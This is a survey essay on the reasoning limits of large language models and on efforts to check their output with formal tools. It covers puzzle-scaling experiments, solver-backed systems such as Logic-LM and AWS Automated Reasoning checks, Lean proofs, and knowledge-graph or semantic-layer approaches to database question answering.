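Some researchers thought that reasoning models still failed in the same way, only on harder problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple tested these models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The most discussed was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

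Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, did worse on larger ones, and solved almost none beyond a certain size. Near that size they also wrote fewer steps, although they had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but their success rate still fell to almost zero at about the same size. The researchers suggested that the models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

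Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He made three main objections:

- In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross by boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing it.
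- A full list of moves for a large tower runs up against the limit on a model's output. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several of the models answered with very high accuracy.

The first objection was correct, and the revised Apple paper leaves out those cases. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

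Lawsen's second point, about the output limit, is much weaker. By his own arithmetic the limit begins to matter at 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first illegal move on ten disks typically came within the first hundred moves, whereas a model that had merely stopped early would have made only correct moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still broke down at around eight disks. They did confirm Lawsen's point about River Crossing. With a boat for four, which makes the puzzle solvable at any size, the model reliably solved it for 100 pairs. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few solutions exist.

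The third objection shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out, since a computer would run the program. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for that reason. A model that writes a correct program has solved the problem for an engineer's purposes, but the more interesting scientific question is why a model that can state the method makes mistakes when following it.

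One answer is that long tasks magnify small errors. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability p to the power 2ⁿ − 1. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
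| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model is the same in every row. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this account with ten disks whose labels were shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. It asked for only the first moves and varied the number requested. Accuracy collapsed as that number grew, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the same arithmetic to get rid of the collapse. They gave each move to a fresh call to a small model, which saw only the current position and the instructions for one step. The software asked repeatedly until one answer led the others by k votes. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins is

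1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each answer is correct with probability 0.999 and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes a little over a million moves, without a mistake, and they didn't need a reasoning model. But they had divided the task into steps beforehand, a part of planning that is easy for this puzzle.

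A constant error rate doesn't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past a hundred moves with ten disks but failed before the fiftieth with twelve, so the size of the puzzle affected even its early moves. Shojaee and colleagues also turned off random token selection in DeepSeek-R1, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the randomness makes a model's mistakes repeatable without making them rarer.

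*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again fell abruptly past a certain size, often by more than 50%, and longer written reasoning didn't reliably help. The paper proposed that a genuine reasoner would decline gradually, so an abrupt fall would indicate pattern matching. But it also gives the formula behind the table above, in which a steady and very low error rate produces an abrupt fall. The results are therefore consistent with either explanation, though they show that users shouldn't extrapolate from small cases to large ones.

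### Failures on record in 2026

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, surveyed a large literature on what still goes wrong. Some of the failures are elementary. Models miscount letters, and they make mistakes when they multiply long numbers without a calculator. Others concern logic:

- Models often recall a fact in one direction only, as with the spouses in the first GPTKB. Researchers call this the reversal curse.
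- Models that know two facts separately often fail to combine them.
- Scores change when a tester reorders the premises, shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question or changes the names in a word problem.

The reversal curse is partly a failure of memory, since a model can usually reverse a fact that appears in its prompt. Hogan and colleagues' question about Turing Award winners required combining facts, and Song and colleagues report that models do this better when prompted to write out their steps. A model can first list the winners and then go through their birthplaces, and any remaining errors are mostly errors of recall.

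Much of the work in the survey dates from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models were common, so the list is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often current models make them. Sensitivity to wording is the kind that matters most to KR researchers, because it means a model's answer depends on something other than the logic of the question.

### What a proof adds

Hogan and colleagues illustrate the second claim with the requests "countries that are islands" and "islands that are countries". In SPARQL, the two requests differ only in the order of two lines, and any value that satisfies both lines in one order also satisfies them in the other. This proves, without any data, that the two requests return the same results on every graph.

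The same method proves other relations between queries. Every result for "countries that are islands" must also appear among the results for "countries", because the first query only adds a condition. Hogan and colleagues call this relation containment. Before installing a system, a hospital could prove that its list of antibiotics safe in pregnancy will never include a drug missing from its list of antibiotics.

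No comparable proof exists for a language model, so testing can only put a limit on its likely failure rate. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of equivalent questions consistently, we can be 95% confident that it is inconsistent on fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs. That is enough for many purposes, but someone who is responsible for every case will want a proof.

The planning test by Corrêa and colleagues measures inconsistency in recent models, because the familiar and disguised versions of each problem are logically identical. GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 problems with familiar names and 152 with random ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and 231. With random names, it solved 18 fewer problems across seven domains and four more in the eighth, so the outcome changed for at least 22 problems. Some of those changes may be chance variation between two runs of the same model, which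 is also a form of inconsistency. Each planner's result was the same on both versions.

The guarantee has limits. If an editor forgot to mark Iceland as an island, both queries will omit it and still agree. Completeness often holds only in principle. Scorpion Maidu would solve every solvable problem given unlimited time and memory, but in 30 minutes it left 126 of the 360 unsolved. But a sound planner that runs out of time returns no plan, while a language model that can't find a plan may return a wrong one.

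Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a checking program and discarded those that failed. A plan is easy to check, because the program only has to carry out its steps. A claim that no plan exists is much harder to check, because the program has to rule out every possible plan. Valmeekam and colleagues give the example of a security analyst who wants to certify that no sequence of actions lets an attacker into a network. When they gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a complete plan, necessarily wrong, for 54. With randomised names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Newer models have probably improved on those figures, but the analyst would still need a complete search procedure that had run to the end.

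## Checking a model's output with formal logic

A program can check a plan easily because planning problems are already in a formal language. Most people ask language models questions in English and get answers in English, so a reasoner can check an answer only after it is translated into logic. Since 2023 researchers have usually used a language model for this translation too, and they call it autoformalisation.

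A typical system has four steps:

1. A language model translates the problem, or an answer it has already given, into formulas.
2. A solver works out what follows from the formulas.
3. If the solver can't process the formulas, it returns an error message, and the model tries again.
4. The software turns the solver's verdict back into English.

Several of these systems use Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". To find out whether a conclusion follows, Prover9 adds the conclusion's negation to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. The conclusion is false if it contradicts the premises, and uncertain otherwise. The language model doesn't have to reason. Lenat and Marcus had proposed a similar division of labour, in which an inference engine would check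 a model's statements.

### The first systems

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) sent each problem to one of four solvers, depending on its type. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used only Prover9, but had the model translate every problem into logic ten times and took the majority verdict. Both papers compared GPT-4 paired with a solver against GPT-4 writing out its reasoning in English.

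| Test | System | GPT-4 reasoning in English | GPT-4 with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA: five-step deductions about fictional characters | Logic-LM | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter: computer-generated facts and rules | Logic-LM | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| | LINC | about 72% | 98.3% |
| FOLIO: short stories written by experts | Logic-LM | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| | LINC | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| LogicalDeduction: puzzles about the order of objects | Logic-LM | 75.3% | 87.6% |
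| AR-LSAT: puzzles from the US law school admission test | Logic-LM | 35.1% | 43.0% |

The solver helped most on ProofWriter, where the problems used to test LINC had about 19 premises each and the sentences were short and regular. GPT-4 reasoning in English did worse as the deductions grew longer, while LINC stayed close to its maximum accuracy. On FOLIO, which has more natural sentences, LINC scored slightly lower, but the difference could have been due to chance.

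On PrOntoQA, all of GPT-4's translations ran without an error, yet 17% of the answers were wrong. Since the solver followed its rules, the faults must have been in the formulas. Olausson and colleagues give an example of such a fault, in which two of the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4 translated both correctly but didn't add that Harry is a person, which a reader would take for granted, so Prover9 returned "uncertain" for the conclusion that Harry gained knowledge.

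Sending error messages back to the model fixes only some of these faults. On FOLIO, the share of GPT-4's translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. The solver can report a missing bracket, but it can't check whether a translation matches the meaning of the English. On the law school puzzles, only a third of the translations ran at first, and Logic-LM used reasoning in English for the rest.

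Subbarao Kambhampati's group, which had built PlanBench, thought that using a model only as a translator wasted most of its knowledge. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) had the model guess a complete plan and used outside programs, called critics, to find its faults. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. It solved 82% when the plan checker VAL reported the errors in its plans for up to 15 rounds. On a version of Blocksworld with misleading names it solved only about 10%, because it rarely guessed anything close to a working plan.

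Kambhampati and colleagues noted that VAL certifies a plan only relative to its description of the actions, and they suggested that language models should help to write those descriptions, with experts correcting them. The competition results of Gemini 3.1 Pro undercut their claim that models can't plan alone, but the case for an outside checker doesn't depend on that claim. When GPT-4 reviewed its own solutions to map-colouring problems, the results got worse because it rejected correct colourings.

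### What Amazon's 99% measures

The best-known commercial version is Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in August 2025. A customer uploads a document, such as an airline's refund policy. A language model turns it into a list of variables and a set of if-then rules, which the customer can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about refunds, three models separately translate the question and answer into the same variables. If all three translations agree in meaning, a solver checks the answer against the rules. The answer is *valid* if the rules and the facts in the question prove it, *invalid* if they refute it, and *satisfiable* if they do neither.

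*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example of a solver catching a chatbot's mistake. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. People over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may also buy credits at 60 cents on the dollar, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. The visit costs $35.75 without credits, but the solver found that using $15 of credits brings the cost down to $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

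AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% in June 2026. The 99% that An and colleagues report is a different quantity, which they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions)

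The system was tested three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The answers were right in 377 pairs and not in the other 186. Over the three runs, the system wrongly approved ten answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 right answers, or 15%. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4%.

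The measure rewards a checker for approving very little. The last two rows of this table are imaginary checkers, added for comparison:

| Checker | Soundness | Right answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1 of 76 (1.3%) |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 18.6% | 33 of 243 (13.6%) |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 396 (7.6%) |
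| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 of 671 (7.3%) |
| Approves nothing | 100% | 0% | none |
| Approves everything | 67.0% | 100% | 558 of 1,689 (33.0%) |

A user who sees an approved answer wants to know how often approved answers are wrong. By that measure, AWS's system did only a little better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the policy without a solver, and Claude approved nearly four times as many right answers. An and colleagues defend measuring how likely any one request is to receive a wrong approval, because their customers run chatbots that answer thousands of questions a day and ask for that figure. These customers can also send an unapproved answer to a member of staff, or back to the model with the solver's objections. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of such revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, though the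 revised answers were judged by the system itself.

AWS advises customers to correct the automatically generated rules, but nobody had done so for this test, which made it harder than normal use. When a person corrected the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, the system approved none of the 18 wrong answers in a small test, down from two, and the share of right answers it approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. But the person had seen some of the test questions while correcting the rules, and a checker that approves 15% of wrong answers would still approve none of 18 about one time in twenty. An and colleagues also made most of their wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition from a right one, which may have made the test easier than normal use. They accept that real models may make different mistakes.

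*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that a language model can never replace a sound checker, because a learned judge's verdict is only probable. The verdicts of AWS's system as a whole are also only probable, since language models write the formulas that its solver checks.

### How a wrong answer passes

The example rule for parental leave in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* looks like this, with `=>` standing for "if … then":

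```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

Suppose that the company's handbook actually has this sentence: "Full-time employees can take parental leave after 12 months, unless they are on a fixed-term contract." A faithful translation needs a variable for the contract and two rules:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12) (not isFixedTerm))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
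(=> isFixedTerm (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

If the model drops the "unless" clause, it produces the shorter rule. Suppose a full-time employee on a fixed-term contract, who has been with the company for 18 months, asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers yes. The software translates the question as `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the answer as `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The solver searches for a case in which the rule and the two facts hold but the answer is false. No such case exists, because the rule forces the answer to be true, so the solver reports that the answer is valid. With the faithful rules, it would have reported that the answer was invalid.

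Every step the solver took was sound, but the rules have no variable for the fixed-term contract. Having three models translate the question doesn't help, because all three will leave the contract out. AWS's tool also generates test scenarios for a reviewer, but it builds them from the same rules, so none would mention a fixed-term contract. AWS's documentation warns of this problem, using the example of a claim that a student may hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the solver may approve the claim, although the software will probably list the fake note as something it could not translate. A customer who ignores that list gets a proof that doesn't take the fake note into account.

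Even if the translation is perfect, the premises may be false, as with the knowledge graph that listed Paris as Turing's birthplace. Here the solver does not check whether the employee's figure of 18 months is correct.

### How often translations go wrong

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) measured the errors three small open models made when translating English sentences into first-order logic. On sentences with seven to ten predicates, only 23.1% of 3,000 translations matched the reference. A solver would have rejected 1,288 of the others as malformed. The remaining 1,020, about a third of the total, were well-formed but didn't match. These are the dangerous ones because a solver would accept them, though some may differ from the reference only in the names they use. On three standard sets with simpler sentences, between 66% and 74% of translations matched.

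To measure the effect on answers, Clark and Katz also passed each model's translations to a deterministic reasoner, which answered a question only if every sentence in it had produced a usable formula. With the translations from the best model for each test, the reasoner gave wrong answers to 13% of the questions it answered on ProofWriter, 11% on a similar test called RuleTaker, and 1% on PrOntoQA.

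Larger models should translate much better. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that compares the meanings of formulas proposed by several generators, reached 96.4% and 100% on two strict test sets when translating into a temporal logic, which describes the order of events. But the researchers had first removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, and a company can't drop half of its policy for those reasons. On driving laws, the main obstacle was that the system lacked the right vocabulary of basic statements.

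Small error rates add up here as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. An and colleagues' system produced 1,467 rules from a 274-page document. If each rule independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 23%.

A second language model is a poor safeguard against wrong translations. On the long sentences, a judge based on one of the small models accepted 97.8% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% of the incorrect ones. Clark and Katz instead used the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules for English that linguists wrote by hand. It produces every reading of a sentence that its rules allow, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. A sentence often has several legitimate readings. "Every student read a book" may mean that they all read the same book or that each read a possibly different one,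 and Clark and Katz cite an audit that found multiple readings in up to 48% of the sentences in translation test sets.

When the reasoner used only certified translations, every answer it gave was right. But it answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions, 70.2% of RuleTaker and 56.7% of PrOntoQA, because one uncertified sentence in a problem stops it from answering. The grammar also permits readings that people wouldn't intend, and in five cases the system accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P". The test sentences were mostly simple and artificial, unlike those in an airline's terms and conditions.

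### Mathematics in 2026

Formal checking has worked best in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem by proving that speeds in the equations of fluid flow can become infinite. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

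Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its users state a theorem in terms of exact definitions and give a proof, which Lean breaks into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of the logic. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however they wrote it. GPT-6 Astra could try thousands of wrong steps without risk to the result, because the kernel would reject them. Anyone can repeat the check on the files that OpenAI published, so, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observes, nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

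The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who used AI heavily in their work, also published Lean proofs. Their September proofs covered three related systems of equations. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) reports that in November they proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force acting on the fluid. They also released a version of this proof that a computer can check.

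The kernel guarantees that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the stated definitions, barring a bug in the kernel. It doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind. OpenAI's theorem establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem, which allow a smooth outside force. The November theorem is stronger because it uses a force of zero, which is also a smooth force. The kernel accepts both, so a reader has to compare the formal statements to see the difference.

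People sometimes get formal statements wrong. On the Lean community's forum (2026), Tomas Skrivan examined a public formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem that somebody claimed to have used. Skrivan remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated and thought the statement was wrong. Among other details, Skrivan pointed to a solution's time limit, *T*, being an ordinary real number. If that means the solution only has to last for some finite time, Lean would accept a proof of something mathematicians have known for decades.

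Even so, translation is a much smaller problem here than it is for an airline's policy. An expert has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which may take a few pages, but the kernel checks the proof, however long it is. In a policy, every rule is a premise, so an expert has to read all of them. Mathematicians also agree on what a smooth function is, whereas Ryanair's policy is unclear about what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel.

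### Where the checkers came from

None of the systems described here uses OWL or one of its reasoners. Prover9 is a theorem prover. Logic-LM used Z3 for the law school puzzles, and Clark and Katz used it to compare formulas. Z3 is a Microsoft solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic and is widely used to verify software. Leonardo de Moura, one of its two original developers, also led the development of Lean. The tools closest to KR were VAL, which comes from automated planning, and Pyke, an expert system that Logic-LM used for the simpler deductions.

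OWL's logic is too restricted to express the sums in the park's admission fee or a theorem about fluids. Theorem provers such as Lean accept much richer statements, but somebody has to supply the proof, and until recently writing one in full detail took experts months or years. Language models have greatly reduced this work. That helps Lean much more than it helps OWL reasoners, which never needed people to write their proofs.

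Software verifiers have the same weak point as policy checkers. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes agents that translate a program into a language with a mature verifier and prove its properties there. The paper warns against calling this end-to-end verification because nobody has formally established that all the translations are faithful.

KR's ideas have been adopted more widely than its languages. AWS's policy is a small knowledge base, with declared variables and rules that an editor can change without changing the solver. Each verdict comes with the rules that support it. The *satisfiable* verdict follows the open-world assumption.

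Rules with exceptions, an old difficulty in KR, are a problem here too. Ryanair's policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but lists exceptions, such as passengers denied boarding. AWS's software translated the general rule and the exception as two unconditional rules. These contradict each other for a passenger who was denied boarding, so the solver reported that the situation was impossible. This is the problem of birds that fly and penguins that don't, which calls for non-monotonic logic. An and colleagues mention Catala, a programming language for legislation that handles exceptions in a similar way, but their own system relies on a person to find the conflict and rewrite the rules. Revising the rules for this policy took several person-hours.

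## Answering questions from knowledge graphs

A solver can check an answer only against premises that somebody has written down. Knowledge graphs contain billions of these, and their builders' main practical proposal is that a language model should take its facts from a graph instead of from its parameters. They call this grounding, and the strongest claim for it is that it cures hallucination. Hogan and colleagues expected it to help most with obscure facts and with questions that join several facts, such as which Turing Award winners were born in Latin America. The only correct answer to that question is Manuel Blum.

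### One question, two designs

Suppose that a graph contains these triples:

- (Manuel Blum, received, Turing Award)
- (Manuel Blum, born in, Caracas)
- (Caracas, located in, Venezuela)
- (Venezuela, part of, Latin America)

In one design, the software fetches triples and puts them in the prompt. It picks out the names in the question, "Turing Award" and "Latin America", and matches each to an entry in the graph. It then collects the triples around those entries, often following links for two or three steps. It ranks the triples by how closely they resemble the question and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to a fixed limit. The model reads these triples as text and writes an answer.

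The matching can fail if the software picks Alan Turing instead of the award, but ranking is a bigger danger with this question. The triple that places Caracas in Venezuela shares no words with the question, while a useless triple stating that the Turing Award is named after Alan Turing shares two. The award also has more than 70 winners, so checking that the list is complete requires every winner's birthplace and the country of every birthplace, which comes to over 200 triples. Even if they all fit in the prompt, the model may skip Blum's line or add a name from its parameters. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) reports that fetching more material does not improve answers in proportion, partly because models pay less attention to some positions in a long prompt.

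In the other design, the model writes a SPARQL query and the database finds the answer:

```
SELECT ?winner WHERE {
  ?winner   ex:received   ex:TuringAward .
  ?winner   ex:bornIn     ?city .
  ?city     ex:locatedIn  ?country .
  ?country  ex:partOf     ex:LatinAmerica .
}
```

When the model only writes the query, it doesn't read the facts and so can't misread them, and the database joins them correctly however many winners there are. But the query has to use the graph's own identifiers. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (Fitch and Kurtz, 2026) gives the example of P552, Wikidata's code for handedness. The query also has to follow the relations as the graph records them. If it looks for winners whose birthplace is directly part of Latin America, skipping the country, it runs but returns nobody.

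A correct query can fail too, because it needs all four triples about Blum and his birthplace. If each had a 98% chance of being in the graph, the query would find him 92% of the time. The rest of the time the result would be empty, as it would be if no Latin American had ever won. An assistant that reports an empty result as "there were no such winners" makes the same mistake as one of the models Hogan and colleagues tested.

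### The insurance experiments

The best-known evidence for grounding comes from Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*. All three worked at data.world, a company that sells software for querying business data through knowledge graphs. They used 13 of the 199 tables in a standard database design for property insurance and wrote 43 questions, ranging from a list of claims with their dates to the total loss on each policy.

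GPT-4 answered every question in two ways. In one, its prompt contained the table definitions, and it wrote a query in SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables. In the other, its prompt contained an OWL ontology of the insurance business, and it wrote a SPARQL query. Software translated the SPARQL into SQL using the researchers' mapping, so both kinds of query ran on the same data. An answer counted as correct if it matched the result of an expert's query.

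GPT-4 answered correctly 16.7% of the time over the tables and 54.2% over the graph. It gave no correct answer to 27 of the 43 questions over the tables, compared with five over the graph. Its SQL queries used columns, values and links between tables that did not exist. Its SPARQL queries mostly had the right start and end points but took a wrong path between them or followed a relation backwards.

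The experiment changed both the form of the data and the amount of explanation, because the ontology explained the business and the table definitions hardly did. The lack of explanation may account for one SQL mistake. Asked for claims by claim number, GPT-4 returned a column called Claim_Identifier, when insurers' claim numbers were in company_claim_number. A new employee could easily make the same mistake. Sequeda and colleagues anticipated the objection that the result was predictable, and replied that nobody had measured the size of the effect.

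In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda (2024) then check GPT-4's queries against the ontology before running them on the database. For example, the ontology defines the relation "sold by agent" as running from a policy to an agent. If GPT-4 writes a query in which an agent is sold by a policy, a rule detects the error and produces an English sentence explaining that an agent is not a kind of policy. GPT-4 receives the faulty query with this explanation and rewrites the query. After three failed repairs, the system answers "unknown".

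With this check, 72.55% of answers were right, 8% were "unknown" and 19.44% were wrong. The table shows the results by type of question, where "metrics" are questions that need sums or averages.

| Questions | Tables, 2023: right | Graph, 2023: right | Graph with check and repair, 2024: right | Graph with check and repair, 2024: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% | 72.6% | 19.4% |
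| Simple, up to four tables | 25.5% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 10.5% |
| Metrics, up to four tables | 37.4% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 18.9% |
| Simple, more than four tables | 0% | 35.7% | 76.3% | 20.2% |
| Metrics, more than four tables | 0% | 38.5% | 60.6% | 31.0% |

Even with the ontology in the prompt, GPT-4 sometimes failed to follow it. It repeatedly linked claims directly to policies, as most people would, but in this ontology a claim concerns a coverage detail, which belongs to a policy. The range and domain rules, which check what kind of thing can be on each side of a relation, caught many of these errors. About 30% of the rules' interventions were more cosmetic, dealing with queries that returned a web-style identifier where a business user would want a name or number.

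Only 42.88% of the answers were right on the first attempt, down from 54.2% the year before. The 2024 figure counts only queries that passed the check straight away, so the drop may mean that the check rejected some correct queries. Allemang and Sequeda did not test this. They also did not try simply asking GPT-4 to look at its query again, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the ontology and how much from retrying. By then, the check and repair were part of a data.world product.

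### Stronger models and simpler descriptions

The insurance questions are public, and others have rerun them. A system called Lucy uses a language model to pick the relevant tables and a constraint solver to work out how they join. According to *Lucy* (2024), GPT-4 alone solved 9 of 45 questions, or 13 when the tables came with a description of each column. Lucy solved 30 without a knowledge graph, compared with the 24 that the graph's developers had reported solving with it.

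The sharpest change came from better models. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, tested 11 of the questions, 20 times each. In 2023, GPT-4 had answered 32.7% correctly when it wrote SQL over the original tables. Early in 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered 64.5% correctly. Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model add three tables that joined some of the others, without human coding, and the scores rose to 84.1% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 90.0% for Sonnet.

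Both work for dbt Labs, which sells an alternative called a semantic layer, a list of a company's metrics, the ways to break them down, and the relations between them. The language model picks from the list, and ordinary software writes the SQL. The semantic layer scored 98.2% and 100% on the extended tables. On the original ones it could answer only eight of the 11 questions, because the other three needed longer chains of joins than it allowed. It returned an error for those three, whereas a wrong SQL query tends to return a believable number.

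*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes how a generated query can return a wrong number. In its insurance database, one table links people to policies and uses a code for each person's role, so it lists both the policy holder and the agent who sold the policy. A query that omits the code counts both. Ai's system declares "holds" and "sold" as separate relations, and the model can choose between them but can't write the join or leave out the code. Each of 38 questions was run three times. Ai's system answered 37 correctly in all three runs, while a model writing SQL directly did so for 21. The direct method gave 29 wrong answers in 114 runs, and seven more that matched the expected result only by coincidence, which happens easily when tables have only a few rows. Ai's system gave no wrong answers and refused once.

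| Test | SQL over the original tables | With extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Sequeda and colleagues, 43 questions | 16.7% | 54.2% (ontology and graph) |
| *Lucy*, 45 questions | 20% | 67% (solver joins the tables) |
| Ganz and Perigaud, 11 questions, GPT-4 in 2023 | 32.7% | 60.5% (semantic layer) |
| Ganz and Perigaud, 11 questions, 2026 models | 64.5% | 84–90% (three added tables); 98–100% (the same, with a semantic layer) |
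| Ai, 38 questions, right on all three runs | 55.3% | 97.4% (model chooses among declared relations) |

These tests are small, and most of the people who ran them had a competing product or system of their own. Ai built the software while looking at the benchmark questions and acknowledges that the direct method received less information. Muller-Molina (2026) reports in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* that another company's software, which needs no hand-made model of the business, answered the same 11 questions correctly in all 220 attempts. Cube, another vendor, argues in *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* that a stronger model will not make up for a missing semantic layer. Ganz and Perigaud's figures partly contradict this, since stronger models roughly doubled the score on unchanged tables.

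Fitch and Kurtz had no such product, and they came closest to separating the effect of the graph from the effect of the explanation. They turned the records of a brain-imaging archive in Tübingen into a graph of about ten million triples, then automatically generated an SQL database from the same ontology, with the same readable names. Their best model answered all 21 test questions in SPARQL and 57% in SQL. When they removed the comments and labels from the ontology, accuracy fell by 19 percentage points in SPARQL and 14 in SQL. With the most abstract version of the ontology, SPARQL accuracy fell to 10%. However, SPARQL had an advantage because they had refined the ontology, the prompt and the questions together over many rounds of testing before generating the SQL version.

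Fitch and Kurtz cite an experiment with terse descriptions in which SPARQL did worse than SQL, 17.2% to 29.7%. This suggests that the explanation of the data matters more than the query language, as does *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025). In that paper, a knowledge graph describing a company's data raised the share of correct or nearly correct answers from 9% to 48%, although the model still wrote SQL.

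The reruns support Sequeda and colleagues on the importance of writing down what the data mean. They give much less support to the narrower claim that this description must be an RDF graph with an OWL ontology. A list of metrics, three extra tables or a set of declared relations worked about as well or better.

### Whether an ontology catches wrong queries

Writing queries is still hard for language models on public graphs, where names can't be changed to suit the model. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes the winning system in a yearly contest. On English questions about DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, it scored between 0.72 and 0.74 out of 1, which was 17% better than the runner-up. It scored above 0.81 on a smaller company graph.

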